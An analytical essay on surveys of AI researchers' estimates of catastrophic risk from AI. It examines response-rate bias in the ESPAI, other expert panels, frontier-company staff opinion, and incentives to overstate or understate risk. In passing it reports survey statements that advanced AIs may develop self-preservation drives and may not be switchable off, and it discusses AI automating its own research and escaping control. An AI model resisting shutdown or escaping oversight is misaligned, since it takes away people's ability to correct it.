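| | Thought "very little" or "a little" (621 people) | Thought "a lot" or "a great deal" (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
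| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |

Two figures in the appendix for researchers who had thought more about the subject can't both be right. If 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability over 10%, their median would be over 10%, but another table puts it at 5%. The 71% figure therefore can't be taken at face value as evidence that researchers who think about the subject become alarmed.

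The shares in the table also don't fit the overall result. They amount to about 1,000 people who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%. Across the whole survey, 38% of 2,704 people, or about 1,030, gave it at least 10%. That would leave only about 30 of the roughly 970 people who had thought "a moderate amount" (3%), compared with 34% and 71% in the groups on either side.

The most likely explanation is that the two figures in the right-hand column were swapped. If 71% of those who had thought more gave over 10% to an extremely good outcome and 41% to an extremely bad one, the total implies about 37% for the middle group, which falls between 34% and 41% as expected. The medians also fit if the table counts answers of exactly 10%. This is a reconstruction, and the table is not reliable until someone confirms it from the survey's open data. If it is right, people who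 had thought more were only slightly more worried on this question.

Even a reliable difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, because thinking about AI risk may persuade people that it is serious, or people who are already worried may think about it more. Grace and colleagues mention both possibilities.

### The dispute over the 15%

Critics usually begin with the response rate. In January 2024, when Grace posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called "lilly" argued that a 15% response rate was too low to support conclusions about what AI researchers think. The commenter thought that many researchers do not worry about AI, would not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The commenter also thought respondents were likely to be younger, less well paid and more familiar with the earlier surveys,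 and noted that leading medical journals ask for much higher response rates, over 60% at JAMA and over 65% at the BMJ.

AI Impacts considers a 15% response rate normal for a survey of this kind. It cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median response rate across 199 online surveys was 26%, and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. Response rates in comparable surveys of AI researchers were not dramatically higher. Zhang and colleagues heard from 20% of the people they invited, and Müller and Bostrom from 31%, with much smaller lists. But lilly was right to find this defence unpersuasive, because low response rates may be a problem for most large surveys.

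A response rate of 60% would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it. If respondents had given the same answers, the share of all invited researchers giving at least 5% could lie anywhere from 34.7% to 74.7%, compared with 8.7% to 93.7% at the actual rate. The median for all invited researchers would fall below 5% only if fewer than 38% of non-respondents would give at least 5%. That is about 20 points lower than the share among respondents, whereas a gap of nine points is enough at the actual rate.

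Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in the same discussion how large the bias was supposed to be. Roughly 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, he said, the true share might be 20%. He thought a threefold difference was implausibly large because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and he would have been surprised by even a twofold one. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were around 1.5-fold, so he guessed the true share might be 30% or 50%.

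Christiano's estimate seems reasonable, and it supports the claim he was defending, that many researchers see a serious risk. But a 1.5-fold difference would be enough to bring the median for an extremely bad outcome below 5%, since that happens at 1.37-fold. Someone can therefore accept his argument and still doubt that the typical AI researcher gives such an outcome a 5% chance.

He also pointed out that non-response distorts comparisons within the survey less than it distorts the absolute numbers. If worried people are over-represented to a similar degree every year, a change in the answers still reflects a change of opinion. The ranking of tasks by when AI will manage them is also less affected, because there is little reason to think non-respondents would order those tasks very differently.

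The commenter also proposed inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100. Even if 30% replied, this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 that lilly calculated for the 2023 payments. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. It is odd for a larger payment to put people off, although an unexpected offer of $100 from a stranger might look like a scam. AI Impacts has since said that paying some respondents much more is one way to estimate the remaining bias.

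### People who stay away on purpose

Some researchers decline for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers' requests for more work. She suspects that the people who do answer have less email or are "keen to have their voices heard", and are therefore more junior. The citation figures support her guess about who replies. But the highly cited authors who answered were about as worried as everyone else, so the figures do not suggest that this pattern of replies makes the survey more alarming.

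Other researchers avoid the survey because of their views. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases, and in 2024 it gave non-respondents a link where they could quickly explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve people out of tens of thousands did so. Two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One objected to its use in campaigns to slow AI down, and the other to "long-term" risks drawing attention away from systemic problems.

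From this, Grace suggests that deliberate avoidance might account for about 10% of non-respondents, thinks even that unlikely, and expects little effect on the results. Her conclusion holds at 10%. If a tenth of non-respondents would all have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and the rest would have answered like the respondents, 52.9% of everyone invited would give at least 5%, and the median would not change. But two out of twelve is 17%, and at that level the share would drop to 49.6%, which would put the median below 5%.

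Twelve people are too few to distinguish between these cases. Even if they were a random sample of non-respondents, the true share of avoiders could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and people who click a link to explain why they aren't answering a survey are hardly a random sample. AI Impacts points out that the ordinary excuses are also ambiguous. Someone who "doesn't have time" might have found 15 minutes for a subject they thought important.

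Recognising who runs the survey might also make researchers more or less likely to respond. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations. These included the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Some invitations had no logo. The combinations of logos all got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute.

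Grace does not present this as a careful experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, and sent small batches one after another. Equal response rates also do not show that the same kinds of people replied, which is a more basic problem. A logo associated with AI risk could attract some worried researchers and put off the same number of sceptics, making the answers more pessimistic without changing the response rate. Comparing the answers under each logo would be a better test, if the batches were large enough.

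AI Impacts has a better argument, based on comparing the 2016 survey with later ones. In 2016 hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was much less famous than it later became. Yet the response rate was somewhat higher that year, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. If name recognition had been drawing in worried people, the median should have risen as the organisations became better known. It did not, but so many respondents answered exactly 5% that the median could have stayed there even if more worried people had replied.

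### A survey with a 4% response rate

The University College London survey has a lower response rate and the opposite headline. It was conducted in summer 2024, according to the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports 4,260 respondents. AI Impacts, which calls the survey O'Donovan et al., gives a response rate of 4%. It adds that the team seems to have excluded 20% of completed questionnaires and does not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias.

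AI Impacts is comparing its own work with a rival's, which is a reason for some caution, but the difference in response rates is large. At a 4% response rate, if half of the respondents hold a view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. Although this survey had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, we can therefore infer less from it about the people who did not answer.

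The lower response rate does not mean that the UCL results are more biased. If a field is evenly split on a question and one side is 1.37 times as likely to reply, respondents will divide 57.8% to 42.2%, whether 4% or 15% of people answer. The bias depends on why people replied. The UCL team wanted to learn about researchers' values and the role of the public, and if its invitation made that clear, it may have attracted people who care more about those subjects than about extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's headline was that its survey suggests researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. That finding is therefore at least as vulnerable to non-response bias as the ESPAI's 5%. The ESPAI has the advantage that its organisers looked up hundreds of the people who did not answer and published how they differed from those who did.

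## Employer, research field and familiarity with the risk arguments

In the 2023 ESPAI, university researchers and industry researchers gave the same median answer on extinction, 5%. Grace and colleagues also compared the two groups on the long-run impact of HLMI, and there industry staff were slightly more hopeful:

| Long-run outcome | Median in industry | Median in academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
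| Good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| Bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry staff were less likely to reply, so an analyst might want to give their answers more weight. Doing so would leave the median at 5%. In each employer group, at least half the respondents answered 5% or less and at least half answered 5% or more, so the same is true of any weighted combination. The mean could change, but the published comparison by employer gives only medians.

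The comparison is a poor guide to opinion at frontier companies, the few firms that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because "industry" also includes banks, chip makers and small start-ups. Suppose a tenth of the industry respondents worked at frontier companies and all of them gave an extremely bad outcome a 50% chance. Without them, the industry median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile. In the survey as a whole, the median and the 45th percentile were both 5%, so the industry median could easily be the same with or without this group.

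### Computer scientists, economists and company staff

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in June 2025, divides experts into finer groups. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. They conclude that the groups expect similar futures, and question the popular idea that economists are sceptical of AI while company staff are optimistic.

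The groups are small, though, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. By a rough calculation, comparing 76 people with 76 others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about as large as the gap between LEAP's experts and the general public on self-driving taxis. The median expert expected 20% of US ride-hailing trips to be driverless by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12%. LEAP could easily miss a smaller difference between professions.

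The sample also underrepresents staff of the top AI laboratories, who made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving these staff members' answers about twice their normal weight, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting cannot show what the people who didn't respond think, and only 20 of the industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If half of a random sample of 20 people hold some view, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%.

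The questions in those first rounds were about progress rather than catastrophe, but the panel has since answered questions about serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both experts and superforecasters put the chance of AI causing a major disaster before mid-century at more than half. Splitting those answers by employer would be more relevant here, if enough employees of frontier AI companies took part. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) treat employees of AI companies as a separate group in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but their survey is about the economy. Another survey of AI researchers, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), ends by calling for separate study of the people who develop frontier systems.

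### Researchers at the frontier companies

Interviews give some idea of what such a study might find. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The interviews were mainly about whether AI will take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement.

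Most of the frontier staff saw a fairly clear path to that point through step-by-step improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and the former employees were divided. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the few who were not very concerned were mostly academics.

These numbers are small, and the sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found 10 of their 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. They present the interviews as a way to learn why researchers hold their views, and they make no claim about how common each view is.

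Views on risk may also differ between frontier companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. TechSpot quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them well. He also said that senior employees were more worried. In the ESPAI, the researchers with the longest experience were slightly less worried than the rest, although senior employees of a young company may not have spent decades in the field.

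Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is higher than the ESPAI median, even though it covers a worse event and a much shorter period. But his job is to work on this danger, and people who join a public argument about it probably have stronger views than colleagues who stay out of it.

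### Four explanations of a difference between employers

Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues mentioned at least four reasons why frontier staff might think differently from academics.

People may choose employers that fit their beliefs. Some participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the frontier companies. Suppose a fifth of new PhDs expect AI to automate research soon, and these people are three times as likely as the others to join a frontier company. They would make up 43% of its recruits, even if nobody changed their mind. The effect on worry about extinction is harder to guess, because a very worried researcher might join a company to make its models safer, or might refuse to help build them.

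Colleagues may influence each other. Frontier staff described regular conversations about self-improving AI, which their leaders encouraged. An academic participant said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If social pressure explains the difference, it could distort academics' answers as much as company staff's.

Insiders may simply know more than outsiders. One participant said that people at the companies had repeatedly heard arguments for why progress would stall and then seen them turn out to be false. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that AI companies have "unmatched data" on their own work. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with no more than general direction from people rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*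 (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

This is quite good evidence that the frontier staff who saw a clear path in 2025 were right, at least about carrying out research. Many participants had expected choosing good ideas to be harder for AI than running experiments. Inside knowledge also explains differences about dates better than differences about extinction. An engineer who sees a model improve every week learns how fast AI is advancing, but may learn much less about whether anyone will be able to control it in ten years.

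Respondents may have a stake in the answers they give. More sceptical participants pointed out that frontier companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

A single survey cannot separate these explanations, since each could produce the same gap on the day of the survey. They do predict different things about the same person over time:

| If the cause is | On joining the company | While working there | After leaving |
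|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of employer | Already holds the view | Little change | Little change |
| Colleagues | Thinks like other researchers | Moves towards the team's opinion | Moves towards the new colleagues' opinion |
| Inside knowledge | Thinks like other researchers | Changes when unpublished results come in | Keeps the view while outsiders catch up |
| Interest | May change with the job offer | Changes with the size of the stake | Changes once the shares are sold |

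Testing these predictions requires surveying the same people repeatedly. Murphy and colleagues note that some earlier surveys of AI researchers matched respondents to the answers they had given years before, so this is feasible. Many ESPAI respondents are students, some of whom will presumably join frontier companies. If those students gave unusual answers before they were hired, choice of employer is at least part of the explanation.

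Former employees' opinions are harder to interpret. Someone who resigns over a disagreement with the company already held that view before leaving, so the mixed opinions of the four former employees fit several of the explanations.

The effect of inside knowledge on estimates could be tested within one company by comparing staff who can use unreleased models with staff who cannot. Both groups have similar colleagues and company shares, so a difference that appeared only after some staff got access would probably come from what they had seen. Survey organisers could also show outsiders the same internal results and check whether their estimates move towards the insiders'. If insiders know more, their forecasts for the next year or two should also turn out more accurate. Social pressure or financial interest alone would have difficulty explaining greater accuracy.

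### A survey of why experts disagree

Researchers also differ in how well they know the arguments for worrying about AI. Field (2025) measured this directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field, who later led the interview study, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, about 10%. Most of those invited had published papers at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the study.

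Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
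| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff again gave similar answers, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Industry staff were no more confident than academics that existing methods can produce AGI, whereas frontier company staff in the later interviews were more confident than academics on a similar question. Improvements in AI between the two studies may explain some of this contrast, but it is another reason not to treat industry in general as a stand-in for the frontier companies.

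The safety researchers were far less inclined to call the risks overstated, but every average in their column is a multiple of one seventh, so the column probably represents just seven people. By the same reasoning, the industry averages are consistent with 14 people. Even with only seven safety researchers, the gap on the first statement is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the seven probably came from one AI safety fellowship, and few people would apply to such a fellowship if they thought the risks were overstated.

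### Knowledge or prior concern

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. (The paper's abstract says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

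People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

The seven safety researchers may explain much of even this modest link. For example, 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. The 15% represents only three or four people out of about 20 to 26. The safety researchers' average of 1.29 means that none of them can have agreed. If all seven knew the term, excluding them raises the share to a little over a fifth, which is still well below 41%, but the difference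 then depends on a handful of people.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This is plausible, since people who understand evolution are more likely to accept it, partly because the arguments for it are good. If AI risk is similar, the answers of researchers who know the arguments deserve more weight, and a survey that mostly reaches people who have never considered them will underestimate the risk.

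Researchers who already worry about the risk may be more likely to learn the terms, just as people who believe in astrology are more likely to learn its vocabulary. Field's four terms come from literature written largely by people who think the risk is serious. A researcher who read a little of it ten years ago and found it silly would probably score low on familiarity. On this reading, giving more weight to people who know the terms would mostly favor those who were already worried.

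Many respondents had also apparently met the main ideas without the terms for them, or had worked them out for themselves. Most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. And 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

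*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives some evidence that people can be concerned before they encounter a particular set of arguments. The Harvard audience was already very worried before the event began, though many had presumably read about the subject, which may have persuaded them.

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Field ran a small one, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, including a piece on AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

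The warnings had no clear effect, which is some evidence that scepticism does not come mainly from ignorance that a short text could correct. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took only five minutes, whereas safety researchers spend years on the arguments. A better test would randomly assign researchers to a course of several weeks that included the best objections as well as the warnings, then ask for their probabilities again some months later.

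## What respondents and survey organisers gain from an answer

A researcher may have a firm opinion about the risk and still report a different one because someone will reward or punish the answer. A simple model illustrates how large the difference could be, though nobody has estimated its values from real respondents.

Let b be the probability of catastrophe, in per cent, that a researcher believes, and r the probability they report. Misreporting costs them a(r − b)², where a measures how much an inaccurate answer bothers or hurts them. Squaring the gap makes a slight exaggeration cheap and a gross one expensive. They also gain w for every percentage point of risk they report, and w is negative for someone who loses by sounding alarmed. Their total payoff is:

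payoff = w·r − a(r − b)²

Reporting one more point brings in w but adds about 2a(r − b) to the cost of misreporting. The researcher does best where the two are equal:

r = b + w/(2a)

For example, a researcher who believes 5% and whose a is 0.2 reports 10% if w is 2 and 2.5% if w is −1.

Anonymity should bring w closer to zero, because employers and funders cannot reward an answer they never see. But an anonymous survey also does little to reward accuracy, so a may be small too. If w fell from 2 to 0.2 and a fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the researcher would still report 10%. Anonymous answers are more honest only if w shrinks by a larger proportion than a. Conscience probably keeps the value of a well above zero for most people, and they have little to gain by lying because one answer among thousands hardly changes the result.

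The ESPAI's published results do not name respondents, but AI Impacts wrote to each researcher individually and paid them $50, so a cautious respondent might have assumed that the organisers could trace their answers. The payment was the same whatever people answered, so it gave nobody a reason to report a higher or lower figure.

Misreporting by a modest minority could still change the headline median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If one in seven of them privately believed the chance was below 5%, the median belief was below 5%. Conversely, 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. If one in five of the rest privately believed the chance was that high, the median belief was at least 10%.

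### Reasons to state a higher or lower risk

No published study seems to measure how much researchers' career or financial interests change their stated estimates of AI risk. For most incentives in this table, the evidence shows at most that the incentive exists.

| Incentive | Likely effect on stated risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Higher | Alarming posts drew very large audiences in 2026 |
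| Funding for safety work | Higher | Plausible only |
| Making a product seem powerful | Higher | Plausible, and disputed |
| Fear of regulation | Lower | Other industries have denied risks; plausible for AI researchers |
| Value of company shares | Either | Many employees hold shares, but the direction is unclear |
| Confidentiality terms | Lower | OpenAI had such terms until 2024; their effect on answers is unknown |
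| Colleagues' disapproval | Towards the group's opinion | Interviews and economic theory |

Alarming posts visibly attract attention on social media. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects posts by AI company staff from September 2026, with their view counts. Evan Hubinger's post putting the chance of extinction above 10% had 40 million views. A reply by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace of progress terrifying, had about 500,000. Hubinger is better known and posted a few hours earlier, so his extinction estimate explains only part of the difference. Survey respondents have no audience, so attention is a much weaker motive for them.

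Safety researchers have a more lasting interest, since their grants and jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously. The usual reply is that people who enter the field must already believe in the danger, because they could earn more by building AI. That is a fair point about why people join, but someone who has spent ten years on the problem might still find it hard to conclude that it is small. The ESPAI included too few safety researchers to move its median much.

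### Warnings as advertising

Company staff who warn of extinction are often accused of advertising. In a Fortune commentary, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that a technology capable of wiping out civilisation can surely handle email, and that companies that need enormous investment have to sell something enormous. He accepts that the danger may be real, but thinks the warnings help to sell the product whether or not anyone intends them to.

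Serazio's own research suggests that companies prefer a different pitch in their paid advertising. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of empowering entrepreneurs. Investors may respond to different messages than television viewers do, but the claim that warnings raise what investors will pay needs evidence, and Serazio's article contains none.

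According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing, a few weeks before his employer, Anthropic, was due to sell shares to the public at a value of up to $2 trillion. Outsiders therefore disagreed about whether the post hurt or helped Anthropic, which in the model means whether w was negative or positive.

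A warning about AI could also raise the value of employees' shares if investors conclude that the products are powerful, or lower it if a government decides to delay them. This makes it harder to interpret the ESPAI's finding that industry and university researchers gave the same median. The two groups may have answered honestly, or opposite incentives within industry may have cancelled out.

### Regulation, reputation and self-deception

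People have argued that AI researchers play down the risk for at least as long as they have argued that researchers exaggerate it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) holds that developers cannot judge the danger of their own products impartially, because strict regulation would threaten their livelihoods. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as earlier cases where industries facing regulation had an interest in denying risks and delaying action. It also reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 paper on AI policy, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, did not disclose their company affiliations in it.

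Readers should have known about those affiliations, but we cannot tell whether the affiliations influenced the paper. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) explains that a person can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. The Meta executive might have held the same opinions as a professor with no company ties.

Colleagues' opinions may matter more than money to a researcher whose salary doesn't depend on the answer. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) describes an earlier economic model in which an adviser leaves out extreme but true statements to avoid looking biased. We can add this to the model above by replacing the reward w·r with a second cost, c(r − n)², where n is the figure that colleagues consider reasonable and c is how much the researcher cares about their approval. The best report is then a weighted average of private belief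 and accepted opinion:

r = (a·b + c·n)/(a + c)

If a and c are equal, a researcher reports the midpoint between their own belief and the respectable answer. A researcher who believes the risk is 20% reports 12.5% in a department where the respectable answer is 5%, and 25% in a company team where it is 30%. Social pressure lowers the stated risk in the department and raises it in the company, and in both it makes colleagues' views look more alike than they are. The academic who told Field and colleagues about the danger of being taken for a "crackpot" was describing a setting where the respectable answer, n, is low.

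*Anonymous Accountability* (2026) cites earlier work in economics that found that agents who know they are being watched will imitate what people expect a good agent to do, which can leave the person relying on them worse off. This is a reason to prefer anonymous surveys to public statements, provided that respondents believe they are anonymous.

Anonymity doesn't help if the incentive has changed the belief itself. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites research showing that conflicts of interest often influence people unconsciously, and that people find justifications afterwards. An engineer who has spent years on a product may sincerely come to think it is safe, and a safety researcher may just as sincerely come to think it is deadly. In the model, b has changed but r still equals b. Asking such people to be honest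 would not change their answers, though paying them for accuracy might lead some to reconsider.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Confidentiality terms are the best-documented reason for staff to keep quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2024), even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all the shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

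A threat of that size can deter people from speaking even if nobody carries it out. A former employee with $2 million in shares who saw a 1% chance of losing them over a social media post would face an expected loss of $20,000 for posting.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so and said he had not known about it. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, except those whose agreements bound both sides not to disparage each other, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

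In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a discussion where former employees could declare whether they were bound by non-disparagement terms, one recalled signing the terms and assuming that a strict reading was too absurd to be intended. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that complained of broad confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation. Six of them withheld their names, The Hill reported.

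These terms were in force when AI Impacts ran the 2023 ESPAI, but they probably had little effect on it. Few invitees can have been former OpenAI staff, and giving a percentage for AI in general does not obviously disparage any one company. The terms matter more for judging public statements made before mid-2024. Former employees who said little about danger in those years may have had nothing alarming to report or may have been protecting their shares.

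### Speaking out in 2026

By July 2026, voicing alarm about AI had become respectable at the largest AI companies. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said there was "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

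An employee takes little risk by signing what the chief executive has signed, and might attract more notice by refusing. The request was also mild, since the signatories addressed it to the US government and did not ask their own employers to slow down. The statement gave no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have signed honestly. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. People who wrongly think their colleagues disagree with them may keep quiet until they see the list of names.

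Jacob Coxon's warning two months later cost him more. He resigned from Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. In an interview reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a sales pitch for Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry, but a warning that led to strict regulation would have cost him money there too.

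Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he expected many colleagues would do the same. He may well mean it, but making a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than offering to make one. Even an actual sacrifice would not show whether the danger is real, because sincere people are often wrong.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their w is negative when they talk to journalists, and their public estimates are too low. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, partly supported this claim. He wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

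This is one man's account of private conversations, and frightening conversations are easier to remember than dull ones. Executives also give worrying figures in public. Axios reports that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, so if he was softening his opinion, his private estimate would have to be even higher. The 25% figure is already several times the ESPAI median, although his phrase covers more than extinction.

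Coxon's wording varied with the setting. In his resignation post he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The next day he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners. The two statements are compatible, since he may consider the race itself irresponsible, but the second gives a milder impression of his opinion.

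### Anonymous sources at Anthropic and OpenAI

People who speak to a journalist anonymously avoid some of these pressures. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report that Axios published on 24 November. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

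The companies did not deny that there was a problem. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Anonymity protected the sources' jobs, but they could still want something from the answer. An employee who is losing an internal argument about a release may hope a news story will help them win it. Several sources told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which seems to contradict Marks. Senior researchers may worry more than senior managers do, or executives may soften their language with their own staff as well as the press, and so look calmer than they are.

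These reports and the ESPAI cover different things, so comparing them can't show that insiders are far more worried than their published 5% implies. Employees can doubt that one model is ready for release without expecting extinction, and the reports refer to "many employees" without giving a percentage. The people in these reports also selected themselves or were selected by a journalist. Nobody has published how many employees saw the July statement and declined to sign it.

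Resignations are even harder to convert into a percentage of staff who are worried. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees. At one, 100 are very worried and a tenth of them resign in public. At the other, 500 are very worried and a fiftieth of them resign in public. Both companies produce ten public resignations, though the second has five times as many very worried employees. The count also leaves out employees who think the danger is exaggerated, because they have no reason to resign over it and newspapers would not report that they stayed.

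The same applies to people who give probabilities under their own names. Hinton has said 10% to 20% and Elon Musk as much as 20%, both well above the median ESPAI answer. Publicity might push such figures up, but journalists also tend to ask for a number from people already known to be worried. To measure the effect of publicity, someone would have to ask the same people with and without their names attached, or randomly assign employees to one of those conditions.

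### How company researchers answer

The University College London survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring commercial interest. Its organisers sorted answers by sector because they expected different institutions and incentives to influence what people worry about. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as we would expect if company staff play down risks, whether on purpose or not.

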